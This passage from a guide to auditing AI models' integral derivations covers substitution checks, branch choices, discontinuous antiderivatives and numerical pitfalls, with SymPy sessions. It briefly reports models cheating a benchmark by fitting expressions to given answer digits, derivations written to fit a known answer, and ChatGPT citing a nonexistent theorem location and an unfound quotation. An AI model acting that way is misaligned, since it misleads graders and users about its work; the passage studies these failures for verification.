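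The estimate is too optimistic for some functions, because a function can be tiny over a whole interval without being zero there. The expressions 1 + e^(−200x) and 1 differ by less than 10⁻¹⁷ everywhere between 0.2 and 5, so they would match at all 60 points in every random draw, even though the first equals 2 at x = 0. A simpler example is |x| and x, which are identical at every positive point. A checker should therefore draw its points from the whole range where the derivation uses the formula.

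Some expressions cannot be evaluated at every point, for example because they contain the logarithm of a negative number. If two equal formulas fail at different points, Desmond's method treats them as different. This was uncommon in practice. In a set of about 150,800 formulas built partly from sines and cosines, 78 timed out and 354 failed for other reasons.

### Signs and branches

Many false passes and false alarms come from the sign of a variable. One example is √(x²) = x, which fails for negative x.

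Logarithms have a similar problem. The rule log(xy) = log x + log y holds for positive x and y but can fail for negative or complex values. A complex number has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2πi, and software returns the one whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π. With x = y = −1, log(xy) is log 1 = 0, but log x + log y is πi + πi = 2πi. The rule √(xy) = √x·√y can fail in the same way. Wolfram Research's documentation gives the example x = −2 and y = −3, where √(xy) is √6 but √x·√y is −√6.

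Computer algebra systems often don't apply rules that students learn at school unless they are given the assumptions those rules need. *Simplifying Symbolic Results* (Gehrs, 2011) shows that MATLAB's `simplify` doesn't combine log(a) + log(b) into log(ab) until the user declares a and b to be positive. If a and b are lengths in the original problem but the checker doesn't declare them positive, a correct step that uses this rule will come back undecided.

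The opposite mistake is to declare a symbol positive when the problem does not. This turns a false identity into a pass:

```
>>> from sympy import symbols, sqrt
>>> x = symbols('x')
>>> p = symbols('p', positive=True)
>>> (sqrt(x**2) - x).subs(x, -3)
6
>>> (sqrt(p**2) - p).subs(p, -3)
0
```

The last result should also be 6. But SymPy had already replaced √(p²) with p because p was declared positive, so the difference was 0 before −3 was substituted. Testing negative numbers can therefore reveal the difference only if the symbol has not been declared positive. The same applies to the range of x inside a substitution.

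How the tester states an assumption can also affect the result. In a mailing-list thread, *Assume positive under the square root* (2025), a SymPy user tried to simplify √(x²) inside a block of code that assumed x to be positive, and got √(x²) back. Declaring the symbol positive when creating it gave the expected answer. An audit log containing only "x assumed positive" would not distinguish these two cases.

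Two systems can also give different results without either being wrong. As Greiner-Petter and colleagues note, the inverse cotangent of −½ is about 2.03 in Maple and −1.11 in Mathematica. The values differ by π, and both have cotangent −½. So when x = ½, the claim that arccot(−x) = −arccot(x) fails in Maple and passes in Mathematica. If a model's derivation depends on such a function, the auditor has to find out which convention the model used.

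### Formulas that should pass

Greiner-Petter and colleagues tested a library of formulas published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nearly all the library's formulas are correct. The researchers started with 9,977 formulas and had 6,623 to test after splitting some and dropping approximations and other unsuitable cases.

When a system could not simplify the difference between a formula's two sides to zero, it plugged in numbers from a set of ten: ±½, ±3/2, ±2 and four complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. The researchers chose these to avoid points where functions often cause problems, such as 0 and ±1. A formula passed only if the difference was below 0.001 for every permitted combination of values, up to 300 combinations.

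| | Maple | Mathematica |
|---|---|---|
| Cases translated, out of 6,623 | 4,114 | 4,713 |
| Confirmed by simplification | 1,084 (26.3%) | 1,235 (26.2%) |
| Remaining cases tested numerically | 2,618 | 3,474 |
| Passed numerically | 698 (26.7%) | 784 (22.6%) |
| Failed numerically | 1,357 (51.8%) | 1,784 (51.4%) |

Each system confirmed about 43% of the formulas it received, counting both kinds of pass. The share would probably be higher for a model's derivations, because they usually involve simpler functions.

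The researchers also ran the numerical test on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed by simplification. Of these, 94 failed for at least one value. In 79 cases Mathematica returned infinity or "indeterminate", which suggests that the test used a point where the formula has no value. One of the other 15 was a duplicate. Twelve of the remaining 14 failed at values that the library's text excluded but its machine-readable records did not, and the last two exposed a bug in Mathematica.

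For 65 formulas, Mathematica's symbolic check gave a difference of zero only under a condition, and the researchers counted these as confirmed. In 30 of them, the condition came from a choice of branch. An auditor should copy any such condition into the log, because the derivation may not satisfy it.

The library's errors were mostly small, such as a missing comma in a list of conditions. For about ten years, the library had also labelled two unrelated functions as Legendre functions, a well-known family in physics. The wrong sign from the team's earlier project was more serious. It also appeared in the printed handbook, and the editors corrected it online in 2017.

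The errors in the software matter more for checking a model's work. Maple 2016 simplified a family of nonzero derivatives to 0, a defect its maker confirmed. A model's false claim that such a derivative is zero would have passed a check with that version. Maple 2020 returned a long sum instead. The researchers compared this sum with the library's formula in the simplest case, where both should reduce to the same expression, and found that the values differed by more than 1 once |z| exceeded 4. They suspected accumulated rounding errors.

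The researchers found that Mathematica got one integral wrong by ln z when they told it not to attach conditions to its answers. For another formula, substituting 3/2 gave the correct difference of 0, but substituting 1.5 crashed the program. That bug dated from 2016, and Wolfram Research fixed it in 2020. In a third case, the difference should have been 0, but Mathematica returned 0.398942 at 1.5 and "indeterminate" at 3/2, because one term in its simplified formula became infinity divided by infinity. Taking a limit instead of substituting the number gave 0.

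If a step passes a symbolic check and the final answer depends on it, it's worth checking again with a second computer algebra system or a direct numerical evaluation, because the second check is unlikely to have the same bug as the first.

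## Checking a single substitution

A change of variable takes only a line or two of a derivation but involves several separate claims. Differentiating x² and getting 2x tests only one of them, so it isn't enough to verify the substitution.

### The parts of a substitution

In the running example, the integral of x³e^(x²) from 0 to 2, all of the following must be right:

1. The relation. The letter u means x² and keeps that meaning throughout.
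2. The derivative. If u = x², then du/dx = 2x.
3. The remaining factors. Once x dx has gone into du, x² must become u and e^(x²) must become e^u.
4. The constant. Since du = 2x dx, x dx equals ½ du.
5. The limits. At x = 0, u is 0, and at x = 2, u is 4.
6. The branch. If an x is left over, the model has to solve u = x² for x and choose between √u and −√u. Here no x is left over.
7. Continuity. The derivative 2x must be continuous from x = 0 to x = 2, and the new integrand ½ue^u must be continuous over every value that u takes on the way.

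*ALPHAINTEGRATOR* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) describes a system in which a small language model chooses each integration rule and a symbolic program applies it. To apply a substitution, the program differentiates the new variable, divides the integrand by that derivative, and replaces the chosen expression wherever it appears. It then solves for the old variable to rewrite whatever is left. The running example doesn't need that last step, because no x is left over.

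One of their examples does need the last step. It integrates x(4x + log x − 2) with y = log x. Dividing by the derivative 1/x gives x²(4x + log x − 2), which still contains x after log x is replaced by y. Solving for x gives x = e^y, and the new integrand is (4e^y + y − 2)e^(2y). Solving for x is safe here because each value of y comes from only one x. The system looks for antiderivatives, so it has no limits to convert. A model that writes out its own derivation has no program to enforce these steps and can make a mistake at any of them.

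### What the derivative check misses

The usual check of the substitution u = x² differentiates x² and compares the result with 2x. It doesn't involve the integrand or the limits, so it can't detect a mistake in either. It also doesn't confirm that u equals x², because x² + 1 has the same derivative.

The table lists faulty versions of the running example. In every one, du/dx = 2x is true, so the derivative check passes. Two further checks together catch all the mistakes. The limits check plugs the original limits into u = g(x). The pull-back check rewrites the new integrand in terms of x, multiplies it by du/dx and divides the product by the original integrand. The fourth column shows this ratio, which should be 1.

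| Mistake | New integral | Value | Pulled-back integrand ÷ original | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ½ ∫₀⁴ ue^u du | 82.397 | 1 | |
| Factor ½ dropped | ∫₀⁴ ue^u du | 164.794 | 2 | Pull-back |
| Factor 2 in place of ½ | 2 ∫₀⁴ ue^u du | 329.589 | 4 | Pull-back |
| Leftover factor u lost | ½ ∫₀⁴ e^u du | 26.799 | 1/x² | Pull-back |
| dx replaced with ½ du, ignoring the x in 2x dx | ½ ∫₀⁴ u^(3/2)e^u du | 148.835 | x | Pull-back |
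| u = x² + 1 chosen, but e^(x²) written as e^u | ½ ∫₁⁵ (u − 1)e^u du | 223.979 | e | Pull-back |
| Old limits kept | ½ ∫₀² ue^u du | 4.195 | 1 | Limits |
| Limits reversed | ½ ∫₄⁰ ue^u du | −82.397 | 1 | Limits |

The wrong values range from about a twentieth of the correct value to four times the correct value, and one has the wrong sign. A model could evaluate each of these new integrals correctly, so checks of the later lines would still pass.

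### The pull-back check

The check has five steps:

1. Collect the model's new integrand, including any constant in front of the integral, into one expression in u.
2. Replace every u with g(x), using the relation the model stated.
3. Multiply by g′(x). The software should calculate this from g, not copy it from the model's du line.
4. Subtract the original integrand.
5. Test whether the difference is zero for every x in the interval, with x declared real.

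For the running example, ½ue^u becomes ½x²e^(x²), multiplying by 2x gives x³e^(x²), and the difference is zero. This SymPy session runs the check on the correct version and then on the one that drops the ½:

```
>>> from sympy import symbols, exp, diff, simplify
>>> x = symbols('x', real=True)
>>> u = symbols('u')
>>> g = x**2
>>> original = x**3*exp(x**2)
>>> new = u*exp(u)/2
>>> simplify(new.subs(u, g)*diff(g, x) - original)
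0
>>> new = u*exp(u)
>>> simplify(new.subs(u, g)*diff(g, x) - original)
x**3*exp(x**2)
```

When the difference isn't zero, dividing the substituted integrand, written back in terms of x, by the original usually shows what went wrong. A ratio of 2 suggests a missing factor of ½, and a ratio of 1/x² suggests a missing factor of x², the leftover u.

If the pull-back check passes on the whole interval, the new limits are g(a) and g(b), and the continuity conditions hold, then the two integrals are equal by the substitution rule. The auditor can therefore prove the step correct without calculating either integral.

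An auditor who only plugs in numbers should avoid x = 1 and x = 0. At x = 1, both 1/x² and x equal 1, so two of the faulty versions in the table would pass. At x = 0, all the faulty versions would pass because both sides are zero.

The derivative check is still worth running because the pull-back check doesn't test the model's du line. Suppose a model wrongly writes du = x dx but then gives the correct integral, ½ ∫₀⁴ ue^u du. The pull-back check passes and the derivative check fails, which matters if the audit covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

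### Checking the limits

The pull-back check compares integrands, so it can't detect wrong limits. To test those, the auditor plugs each original limit into g and compares the results, in order, with the limits the model wrote.

*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, includes a scripted learner who has to integrate x(x² + 1)³ from 0 to 2. The learner correctly chooses u = x² + 1 and reaches u⁴/8, but then plugs in 0 and 2, the limits for x, and reports an answer of 2. The limits for u are 1 and 5, which give (625 − 1)/8 = 78. The pull-back check still passes, because ½u³ multiplied by 2x is x(x² + 1)³. Checking the antiderivative by differentiation doesn't catch the error either, because the derivative of (x² + 1)⁴/8 is the original integrand.

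Students make this mistake too. *Some pros and cons of implementing parallel and block teachings for mathematics* (2018) reports that many students often forget to replace the limits after introducing a new variable, but gives no count.

*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* accepts two repairs. The learner can convert the limits to 1 and 5, or rewrite u⁴/8 as (x² + 1)⁴/8 and plug in 0 and 2. The second repair needs no limits for u, so a checker that required 1 and 5 would wrongly flag it. The auditor therefore has to determine which variable a pair of limits belongs to before testing it.

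The order of the limits matters too. *Benchmarking AI Mathematical Capabilities* (2025) tested seven models on calculus problems in late 2024. One problem asked for the integral of −1/(√x(1 + √x)²) from 16 down to 4, which is 4/15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet integrated from 4 up to 16 and got −4/15. With u = 1 + √x, the correct limits run from 5 down to 3, but a checker that ignored their order would also have accepted 3 up to 5. The auditor should also take the original limits from the question itself. If a model miscopies the limits and then converts them correctly, a comparison with the model's own first line will miss the error.

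A wrong method can also give the correct limits. In the running example, a model that plugged 0 and 2 into the derivative 2x instead of x² would still get 0 and 4. If the integral started at x = 1, the same mistake would give a lower limit of 2 instead of 1.

An example in SymPy's documentation reverses a substitution and compares the result, including the limits, with the original integral. This works because x runs from 0 to 1 in the example and the reverse substitution uses the positive root. In general, the limits for u don't determine the limits for x. If u = x², a limit of u = 1 could have come from x = 1 or x = −1, so it's safer to start from the original limits and calculate u at each.

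### Choosing a branch

When an x is left over, solving for it can introduce a mistake that affects only part of the interval. For example, the integral of x² from −1 to 2 is (8 + 1)/3 = 3. With u = x², the new integrand is again ½x du, with an x left over. If the model replaces x with √u throughout, it gets ½ ∫₁⁴ √u du, which equals 7/3. The derivative is right, and so are the limits, since u is 1 at x = −1 and 4 at x = 2.

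The mistake is that x = √u is false when x is negative. In the pull-back check, ½√u becomes ½√(x²), which is ½|x| for real x. Multiplying by 2x gives x|x|. This equals x² when x is positive but −x² when x is negative, so the check fails. If the tester has declared the variable positive, the check passes:

```
>>> from sympy import symbols, sqrt
>>> x = symbols('x', real=True)
>>> p = symbols('p', positive=True)
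>>> n = symbols('n', negative=True)
>>> u = symbols('u')
>>> (sqrt(u)/2).subs(u, x**2)*2*x - x**2 == 0
False
>>> ((sqrt(u)/2).subs(u, x**2)*2*x - x**2).subs(x, -1)
-2
>>> (sqrt(u)/2).subs(u, p**2)*2*p - p**2
0
>>> (-sqrt(u)/2).subs(u, n**2)*2*n - n**2
0
```

The −2 is the difference at x = −1, where the original integrand is 1 and the pulled-back one is −1. The first 0 is a false pass because the interval from −1 to 2 includes negative numbers.

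Plugging in numbers catches the mistake only if at least one of them is negative. A third of the interval lies below zero, so the probability that ten points drawn from it at random all miss the negative part is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Choosing at least one point on each side of zero removes the risk.

Splitting the interval at 0, where x² stops falling and starts rising, repairs the derivation. From −1 to 0, x = −√u and u runs from 1 down to 0, so this part is −½ ∫₁⁰ √u du = 1/3. From 0 to 2, x = √u and u runs from 0 to 4, so this part is ½ ∫₀⁴ √u du = 8/3. The total is 3. The faulty version gave 7/3 because it counted the left part as −1/3.

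The same method works for other substitutions. The auditor splits the integral at the points inside the interval where g′(x) changes sign and uses the formula for x that holds on each piece. The auditor then runs the pull-back check on each piece separately, declaring x positive or negative only if it has that sign throughout the piece. The last command in the session above does this for the left piece, using −½√u and a variable declared negative.

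### Continuity

A substitution can pass the derivative, pull-back and limits checks and still be invalid, as with u = ln|x| earlier. One problem in *Benchmarking AI Mathematical Capabilities* is to integrate (1 + 1/x³)⁴/x⁴ from −1 to 1. The natural choice is u = 1 + 1/x³, with du/dx = −3/x⁴. The new integrand is −u⁴/3, which pulls back exactly to the original. The limits become u = 0 and u = 2, so the new integral is −32/15, which is also the value in the paper's answer key.

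But the original integrand is never negative, so its integral can't be negative. Near x = 0 the integrand grows roughly like 1/x¹⁶, and the integral diverges. The substitution fails because u is undefined at x = 0. As x rises from −1 towards 0, u falls from 0 without limit, and as x increases from 0, u falls from infinity to 2, so u does not run continuously from 0 to 2 as the new integral requires.

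Gemini Advanced and Perplexity gave −32/15 at the first attempt, and the graders marked it correct. The graders marked the other five models' different answers wrong and told those models to use substitution, after which ChatGPT 4o, Copilot Pro and Mistral AI also gave −32/15. The paper doesn't record the rejected answers, so some of them may have been the correct one, that the integral diverges. In September, all seven models had found the antiderivative of a very similar function, (6 + 1/x³)⁵/x⁴, in a problem with no limits of integration and therefore no interval containing 0.

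Software that carries out a substitution may leave the user to check continuity. According to Wolfram's documentation, its change-of-variable command assumes that the transformation is differentiable wherever it is defined. The function 1 + 1/x³ meets that assumption because 0 is not in its domain. An auditor should look for points in the original interval where a denominator is zero, a logarithm's argument reaches zero, or a function such as tan x jumps. The auditor should test the antiderivative in a similar way later, when checking the whole integral.

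The new integrand must also be continuous over all the values that u takes, which may extend beyond the new limits. If u = sin x and x runs from 0 to π, both limits for u are 0, but u rises to 1 and returns to 0. A new integrand with √(1 − u²) in its denominator can therefore be defined at both limits but is undefined at u = 1.

### Equal limits and false zeros

When a substitution gives u the same value at both ends of the interval, the new integral has equal limits, so it appears to be zero even though the original integral often isn't.

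A reader raised this problem in *When Integration by Substitution Goes Wrong*, a post on The Math Doctors, a website that answers questions about mathematics. The reader wanted the integral of (4x³ + 6x² + 2x)³(x² + x)⁵ from −1 to 0. Substituting u = x² + x makes both limits 0, so the reader concluded, without working out the new integrand, that the integral was zero. The conclusion was right, but the same argument would give zero for any integrand over that interval. The post applies it to 2x, whose integral there is −1.

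The two integrals differ in whether a single integrand in u is valid over the whole interval. The reader's integrand factors as 8(x² + x)⁸(2x + 1)³. Since (2x + 1)² = 1 + 4u, it becomes 8u⁸(1 + 4u) du, which contains no x and requires no choice of branch. The pull-back check passes for every x, the continuity conditions hold, and the integral is zero.

The post gives the new integrand as u⁸(1 + 4u) because it drops a factor of 2 before cubing. The integral is zero, so the missing factor of 8 doesn't change the answer, and a check of the final value would not find the error. The pull-back check would find it, because at x = 1 the original integrand is 55,296 and the pulled-back one is 6,912, an eighth as much.

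For the integrand 2x, the substitution requires choosing a branch. Solving u = x² + x gives x = (−1 − √(1 + 4u))/2 when x is below −½ and x = (−1 + √(1 + 4u))/2 when it is above. Using the plus sign throughout wrongly gives zero for the integral. The pull-back check fails at x = −¾, for instance, where the pulled-back integrand is 0.5 and the original is −1.5. The Math Doctors repair the derivation by splitting the interval at −½, which gives integrals of −¾ and −¼, for a total of −1.

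The same post works through the integral of cos²x from 0 to 2π with u = cos x. Both limits become u = 1, which gives 0, but the integral is π. The error comes from replacing sin x with √(1 − u²) when rewriting dx, which is false from π to 2π, where sin x is negative. In terms of x, the new integrand is cos²x on the first half of the interval and −cos²x on the second, so the halves contribute π/2 and −π/2, which cancel. Splitting the interval at π and using the correct sign on each half gives π. The new integrand is unbounded at u = 1 and u = −1, so a strict derivation must treat each half as an improper integral.

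The Math Doctors' *Another Tricky Integration by Substitution* describes a reader's failed attempt to find the integral of x·f(sin x) from 0 to π, given that the integral of f(sin x) over the same interval is r. The reader substituted u = sin x, which made both limits 0, and got zero. The correct answer is πr/2, which is about 7.402 when f(t) = t² + 1. The reader had replaced x with arcsin u, but arcsin never returns a value above π/2, so the replacement is wrong for x between π/2 and π.

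An auditor shouldn't reject a substitution just because its limits are equal. A textbook exercise cited in the first post is to integrate x(x² + 1)³ from −1 to 1, where u = x² + 1 gives limits of 2 and 2. The new integrand is ½u³, which contains no leftover x, and zero is correct. The auditor needs the new integrand to run the pull-back check. If a model goes from equal limits to zero without writing one, the log should record the step as untested.

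The standard rule doesn't require a substitution g to be one-to-one, so rejecting every substitution that isn't would also be a mistake. *Mathematical Analysis Volume I* (2023) does include this condition, but unlike the standard rule, it doesn't require g to have a derivative at the ends of the interval.

When The Math Doctors asked ChatGPT about the reader's attempt, it correctly explained that sin x rises and falls between 0 and π, but wrongly stated that the standard rule requires a one-to-one substitution. Asked for sources, it cited a "Theorem 1.22" in section 5.10 of Apostol's calculus textbook. The post's author found the actual theorem in section 5.7, without that condition. ChatGPT also attributed a quotation to Spivak's textbook that the author couldn't find in the relevant chapters. The author had at first believed that the substitution must be one-to-one. An auditor who took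 the condition from such an answer would flag correct derivations as wrong, so auditors should take the conditions from the theorem itself.

### How often models make these mistakes

Nobody appears to have published a count of models' substitution mistakes by type. Existing studies record individual cases, grade only final answers, or count mistakes in other techniques.

*Benchmarking AI Mathematical Capabilities* includes the integral of xe^(−x²/2) from √2 to √6, which is similar to the running example. Six of the seven models got it right at the first attempt, and the seventh, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got it right after the graders said its answer was wrong. The paper doesn't describe the mistake. These models are now about two years old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

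Larger tests mostly compare final answers. *U-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of university mathematics, labels 83 of its problems as tests of the substitution rule. Its grading compares a model's answer with a reference answer and ignores differences that don't matter, such as the constant 1/126 between the two antiderivatives in one sample problem. But when an answer is wrong, this comparison can't show whether the model lost a factor, kept the old limits or made a mistake after the substitution. Ünsal and colleagues also graded only final answers when they gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 integrals, of which it solved 65.5%. They checked some of its solutions by hand and found that typical mistakes included wrong signs in integration by parts and simple arithmetic errors, but didn't count them.

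In *INTEGRALBENCH*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 317 graduate-level definite integrals and sorted the failures into five types: answers cut off by the length limit, endless repetition, wrong formatting, refusals to give a formula, and correct formulas with wrong decimal values, which were the most common. None of these types covers a mistake in the derivation, such as a faulty substitution, although the best model failed to give a correct formula for 44% of the problems in three attempts.

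The closest thing to a count covers sign errors in integration by parts. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) gave each of five open-weight models 1,294 integrals that required this technique. They kept the answers that were wrong only in a sign, which numbered between 36 and 143 per model, or about 3% to 11% of the integrals. In one of the determinants they also studied, a model wrote a minus sign where a plus belonged. Every later calculation was correct, but the model answered 323 instead of 83.

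A dropped ½ in a substitution would carry through a derivation in the same way, but these figures don't show how often that happens. One way to find out would be to run the pull-back and limits checks on models' written solutions to the 83 substitution problems in *U-MATH*.

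## Checking the whole integral

A whole-integral check compares the original integral with the model's final answer and ignores the steps in between, including any substitutions. If the answer is an antiderivative, the auditor differentiates it and compares the result with the integrand. If the answer is a number, the auditor computes the original integral numerically and compares the two values.

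### Both checks on the running example

Replacing u with x² in line 4 of the derivation, and including the factor ½, gives the antiderivative ½(x² − 1)e^(x²). This SymPy session differentiates it, subtracts the integrand, and then computes the integral from 0 to 2 numerically:

```
>>> from sympy import symbols, exp, diff, simplify, Integral
>>> x = symbols('x', real=True)
>>> F = (x**2 - 1)*exp(x**2)/2
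>>> simplify(diff(F, x) - x**3*exp(x**2))
0
>>> Integral(x**3*exp(x**2), (x, 0, 2)).evalf()
82.3972250497164
```

The capital letter in `Integral` matters because calling `evalf` on an `Integral` evaluates the integrand at many points and takes a weighted sum, whereas `integrate` looks for an antiderivative first and could make the same mistake as the model.

The numerical check catches all seven faulty versions from the previous section, because none of them gives 82.397. Differentiation catches only five, because the versions with old or reversed limits have the correct antiderivative. A definite integral therefore needs the numerical check too.

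Neither check locates the mistake. A value of 164.794 is twice the correct one, but the model could have dropped the ½ during the substitution or doubled something while integrating by parts. To narrow it down, the auditor can compute each intermediate integral. If one of them is ∫₀⁴ ue^u du, which equals 164.794, the mistake is in the change of variable or earlier.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a search in which Google's Gemini Deep Think proposed intermediate expressions for an integral and wrote a Python function to evaluate each one. A search program scored them against a high-precision numerical value and discarded over 80% of about 600 branches early. The researchers then asked a larger version of the model to verify the proofs, because an expression can match the numerical value even if its derivation is wrong.

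A check of the final result can also catch a mistake that no check of the steps would find. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a SymPy-based system caught a tampered final answer that gave a parameter's range as −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. But the whole system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time.

### A correct derivative but a wrong integral

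Differentiation can pass an antiderivative that gives the wrong value for a definite integral. Suppose a model has to integrate 1/(2 + cos x) from 0 to 2π and finds

F(x) = (2/√3) arctan(tan(x/2)/√3).

With t = tan(x/2), the derivative of F is (1 + t²)/(3 + t²). Since cos x = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), the denominator 2 + cos x equals (3 + t²)/(1 + t²), so the derivative is 1/(2 + cos x) wherever F is defined. But tan 0 and tan π are both 0, so F(2π) − F(0) = 0. The integral can't be zero, because the integrand is never less than 1/3. Its value is 2π/√3, or about 3.628.

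The mistake comes from a jump in F at x = π. As x rises towards π, tan(x/2) grows without limit and F approaches π/√3, about 1.814. Just past π, tan(x/2) is large and negative, so F restarts near −1.814 and climbs back to 0 at 2π. F therefore rises by 1.814 on each half of the interval, but the drop of 3.628 at π cancels both rises.

The fundamental theorem of calculus requires an antiderivative that is continuous on the whole interval. Jeffrey and Stoutemyer (2019), in *The importance of being continuously continuous*, point out that computer algebra systems may not return one, even when the integrand is continuous. According to *Discontinuous Antiderivatives*, a post on a website for Maple users, Maple and Mathematica gave the F above for this integrand. A model that takes its antiderivative from such software can therefore get the wrong integral without making a mistake of its own.

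Differentiation can't detect a jump because the constant of integration can differ on either side of it. A contributor to the online discussion *Integral of log() and exp() failing the derivative check* suggests treating "+ C" as a function C(x) whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. For example, adding 5 to F for every x above π leaves the derivative unchanged wherever it exists but changes F(2π) − F(0) from 0 to 5.

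David Jeffrey and Albert Rich published a remedy in 1994, and Langmead's *TRIGINT* describes its implementation in the computer algebra system REDUCE. The program calculates the size of the jump, K, as the limit of F just before the jump minus the limit just after it. It then adds K⌊(x − b)/p⌋ to F, where b is the position of a jump, p is the distance between jumps, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Here b = π, p = 2π and K = 2π/√3. The rounded term is −1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 2π, so the corrected antiderivative rises by K, the correct value of the integral. The interval from 0 to 4π contains two jumps, and the formula correctly gives 4π/√3. The corrected formula still has no value at x = π, where tan(x/2) is undefined, so anyone integrating up to π has to take a limit.

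Some integrals have a neater repair. On a Mathematica mailing list, Cantrell (2007) gave the antiderivative

(x − 2 arctan(sin x/(cos x + 2 + √3)))/√3,

which is continuous for every real x because its denominator is never zero. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2π/√3 at x = 2π.

Differentiation still catches ordinary slips well. Langmead's documentation gives 2 arctan(3 tan(x/2))/3 as an antiderivative of 3/(5 − 4 cos x). Its derivative is only a third of the integrand, so the division by 3 is a misprint. Removing it makes the derivative correct, but the formula still jumps at x = π. To find jumps, an auditor can look for points in the interval where the antiderivative F is undefined and compare the limits on either side, or compare F(b) − F(a) with a numerical integral from a to b.

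Computing the exact integral with a computer algebra system is a less independent test. In *Bug in integration 4, Maple V to Maple 7* (2000), a user reported that Maple got a family of trigonometric integrals wrong when their constants were symbolic. When the constants were numbers, it gave the correct value for one of them, about 2.40245. Robert Israel replied that Maple was finding an antiderivative but missing some of its discontinuities. The bug is old, but software that integrates this way could make the same mistake as a model.

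Comparing the derivative with the integrand can also be inconclusive. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, note that checking an integral by differentiating is often easy, but it depends on good simplification tools and is sometimes difficult or impossible. Abbasi (2025), in *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests*, compares eight systems on 85,963 integrals, but only the scripts for Mathematica, Maple and Rubi (a rule-based integrator) verify the antiderivatives. The test records store "passed" and "verified" in separate fields. An audit log should do the same, since an unverified antiderivative may still be correct.

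### Where numerical integration goes wrong

A numerical routine evaluates the integrand at finitely many points, so it can return a number for an integral that doesn't exist, or a wrong number if those points are badly placed.

*DIAG* (2026) describes a persistent mistake in which small language models integrate 1/x² from −1 to 1 using the antiderivative −1/x and report −2. The function −1/x does differentiate to 1/x², but the integral diverges at x = 0, and a positive function can't have a negative integral. A follow-up problem uses the integral of 1/(x − 2)² from 1 to 4, where the same method gives −3/2. The singularity (the point where the integrand is unbounded) is now at x = 2, so that a model can't avoid the mistake just by watching for x = 0.

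The midpoint rule also gives a finite value for the integral of 1/x². It divides the interval into equal strips and multiplies each strip's width by the integrand's value at its centre, then adds the results. With 100 strips it gives about 491, and with 1,000 strips about 4,933. This growth shows that the integral diverges, but an auditor who ran the calculation only once would not see it.

The integral of 1/x from −1 to 1 is more dangerous, because both whole-integral checks can pass. The antiderivative ln|x| has the right derivative and gives ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. The midpoint rule also gives 0 with any even number of strips, since each negative value on the left cancels a positive one on the right. But the answer is wrong because the integral diverges on each side of 0, as integrating the two sides separately shows. An auditor should therefore look for singularities before running a numerical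 check and split the interval at each one.

A singularity can also cause a false alarm when the integral does exist. The integral of 1/√x from 0 to 1 is 2, but the midpoint rule converges to it slowly. Even with a million strips, the result is about 0.03% too low, which is 15 times the 0.002% tolerance that Shalyt and colleagues used in ASyMOB. Substituting x = t² turns the integrand into the constant 2, which the midpoint rule integrates exactly. Many numerical libraries also have routines designed for singularities at the ends of an interval.

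Numerical integration can give a wrong value for an oscillating function when the spacing between sample points is a multiple of the function's period. The integral of sin²(64x) from 0 to π is π/2. The trapezium rule, which uses straight lines to join the integrand's values at the edges of the strips, gives 0 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 strips, because the integrand is zero at every edge. A program that doubled the number of strips until two results agreed would stop at once and report 0. The midpoint rule with 64 strips samples the integrand only at its peaks and gives π, twice the correct value. Repeating the calculation with a number of strips that isn't a power of 2, such as 1,001, would reveal the problem.

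If an integral contains letters other than the variable of integration, a numerical check needs a value for each letter. It is then an instance check, which tests a general claim only at particular values. Suppose a model claims that the integral of 1/(a + cos x) from 0 to 2π is 2π/√(2a − 1). The correct formula for a above 1 is 2π/√(a² − 1). Both formulas give 2π/√3 at a = 2, but at a = 3 the model's formula gives 2.810 and the integral is 2.221. The correct formula also needs a minus sign when a is below −1, so the test values should include some from every range that the question allows.

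Testing at random values can also miss exceptions. The integral of xⁿ from 1 to 2 is (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1), except at n = −1, where it is ln 2. A random decimal will almost never be exactly −1, so the auditor has to test such values separately.

Tolerances differ between systems. IntegralBench, a benchmark of definite integrals by Tang and colleagues, accepts a number within 10⁻⁶ of the reference value. In the running example, where the exact value is about 82.397225, the answer 82.397 would fail this test but pass ASyMOB's relative tolerance.

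Agreement to a few digits is also weak evidence if the model already has the number. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark whose questions include a five-digit approximation of the answer. Models sometimes cheated by constructing an expression that fit those digits, so a language model now screens the answers for unusually specific constants like √30261/26 and other signs of fitting. In the running example, √6789.3 also rounds to 82.397, but it is wrong because it is about 82.39721 and the integral is about 82.39723.

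### Errors that cancel

Even a whole-integral check with perfect precision can pass a derivation that contains mistakes. Here is another version of the running example:

1. Let u = x², so du = x dx.
2. Hence ∫₀² x³e^(x²) dx = ∫₀⁴ ue^u du.
3. Integrating by parts, ∫ ue^u du = ½(u − 1)e^u + C.
4. The integral is therefore ½(3e⁴ + 1) ≈ 82.397.

Line 1 should say du = 2x dx. Line 2 follows correctly from the wrong du, so it equates two integrals whose values are 82.397 and 164.794. In line 3, the derivative of ½(u − 1)e^u is ½ue^u, not ue^u, so the antiderivative is half what it should be. This halving cancels the doubling from the substitution, so the final answer is exactly right.

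Both whole-integral checks pass. Replacing u with x² in line 3 gives ½(x² − 1)e^(x²), whose derivative is the original integrand, and the numerical integral is 82.397. A stricter tolerance or more digits wouldn't reveal the mistakes, because the final answer is correct. Local checks do reveal them. The pull-back check on line 2 gives a ratio of 2, and differentiating the antiderivative in line 3 gives ½ of the integrand there. The two errors cancel because these ratios multiply to 1.

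Sign errors can cancel in the same way. If a model reverses the limits during the substitution and later subtracts the values at the limits in the wrong order, it still gets the right answer.

Two unrelated mistakes will rarely cancel exactly. Cancellation is more likely when a model already has the answer and writes a later line to fit it. Grading only the answers can't measure how often this happens. Ünsal and colleagues graded GPT-4o-mini this way, so they would have counted a derivation like the one above as a success.

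### How current systems use whole-integral checks

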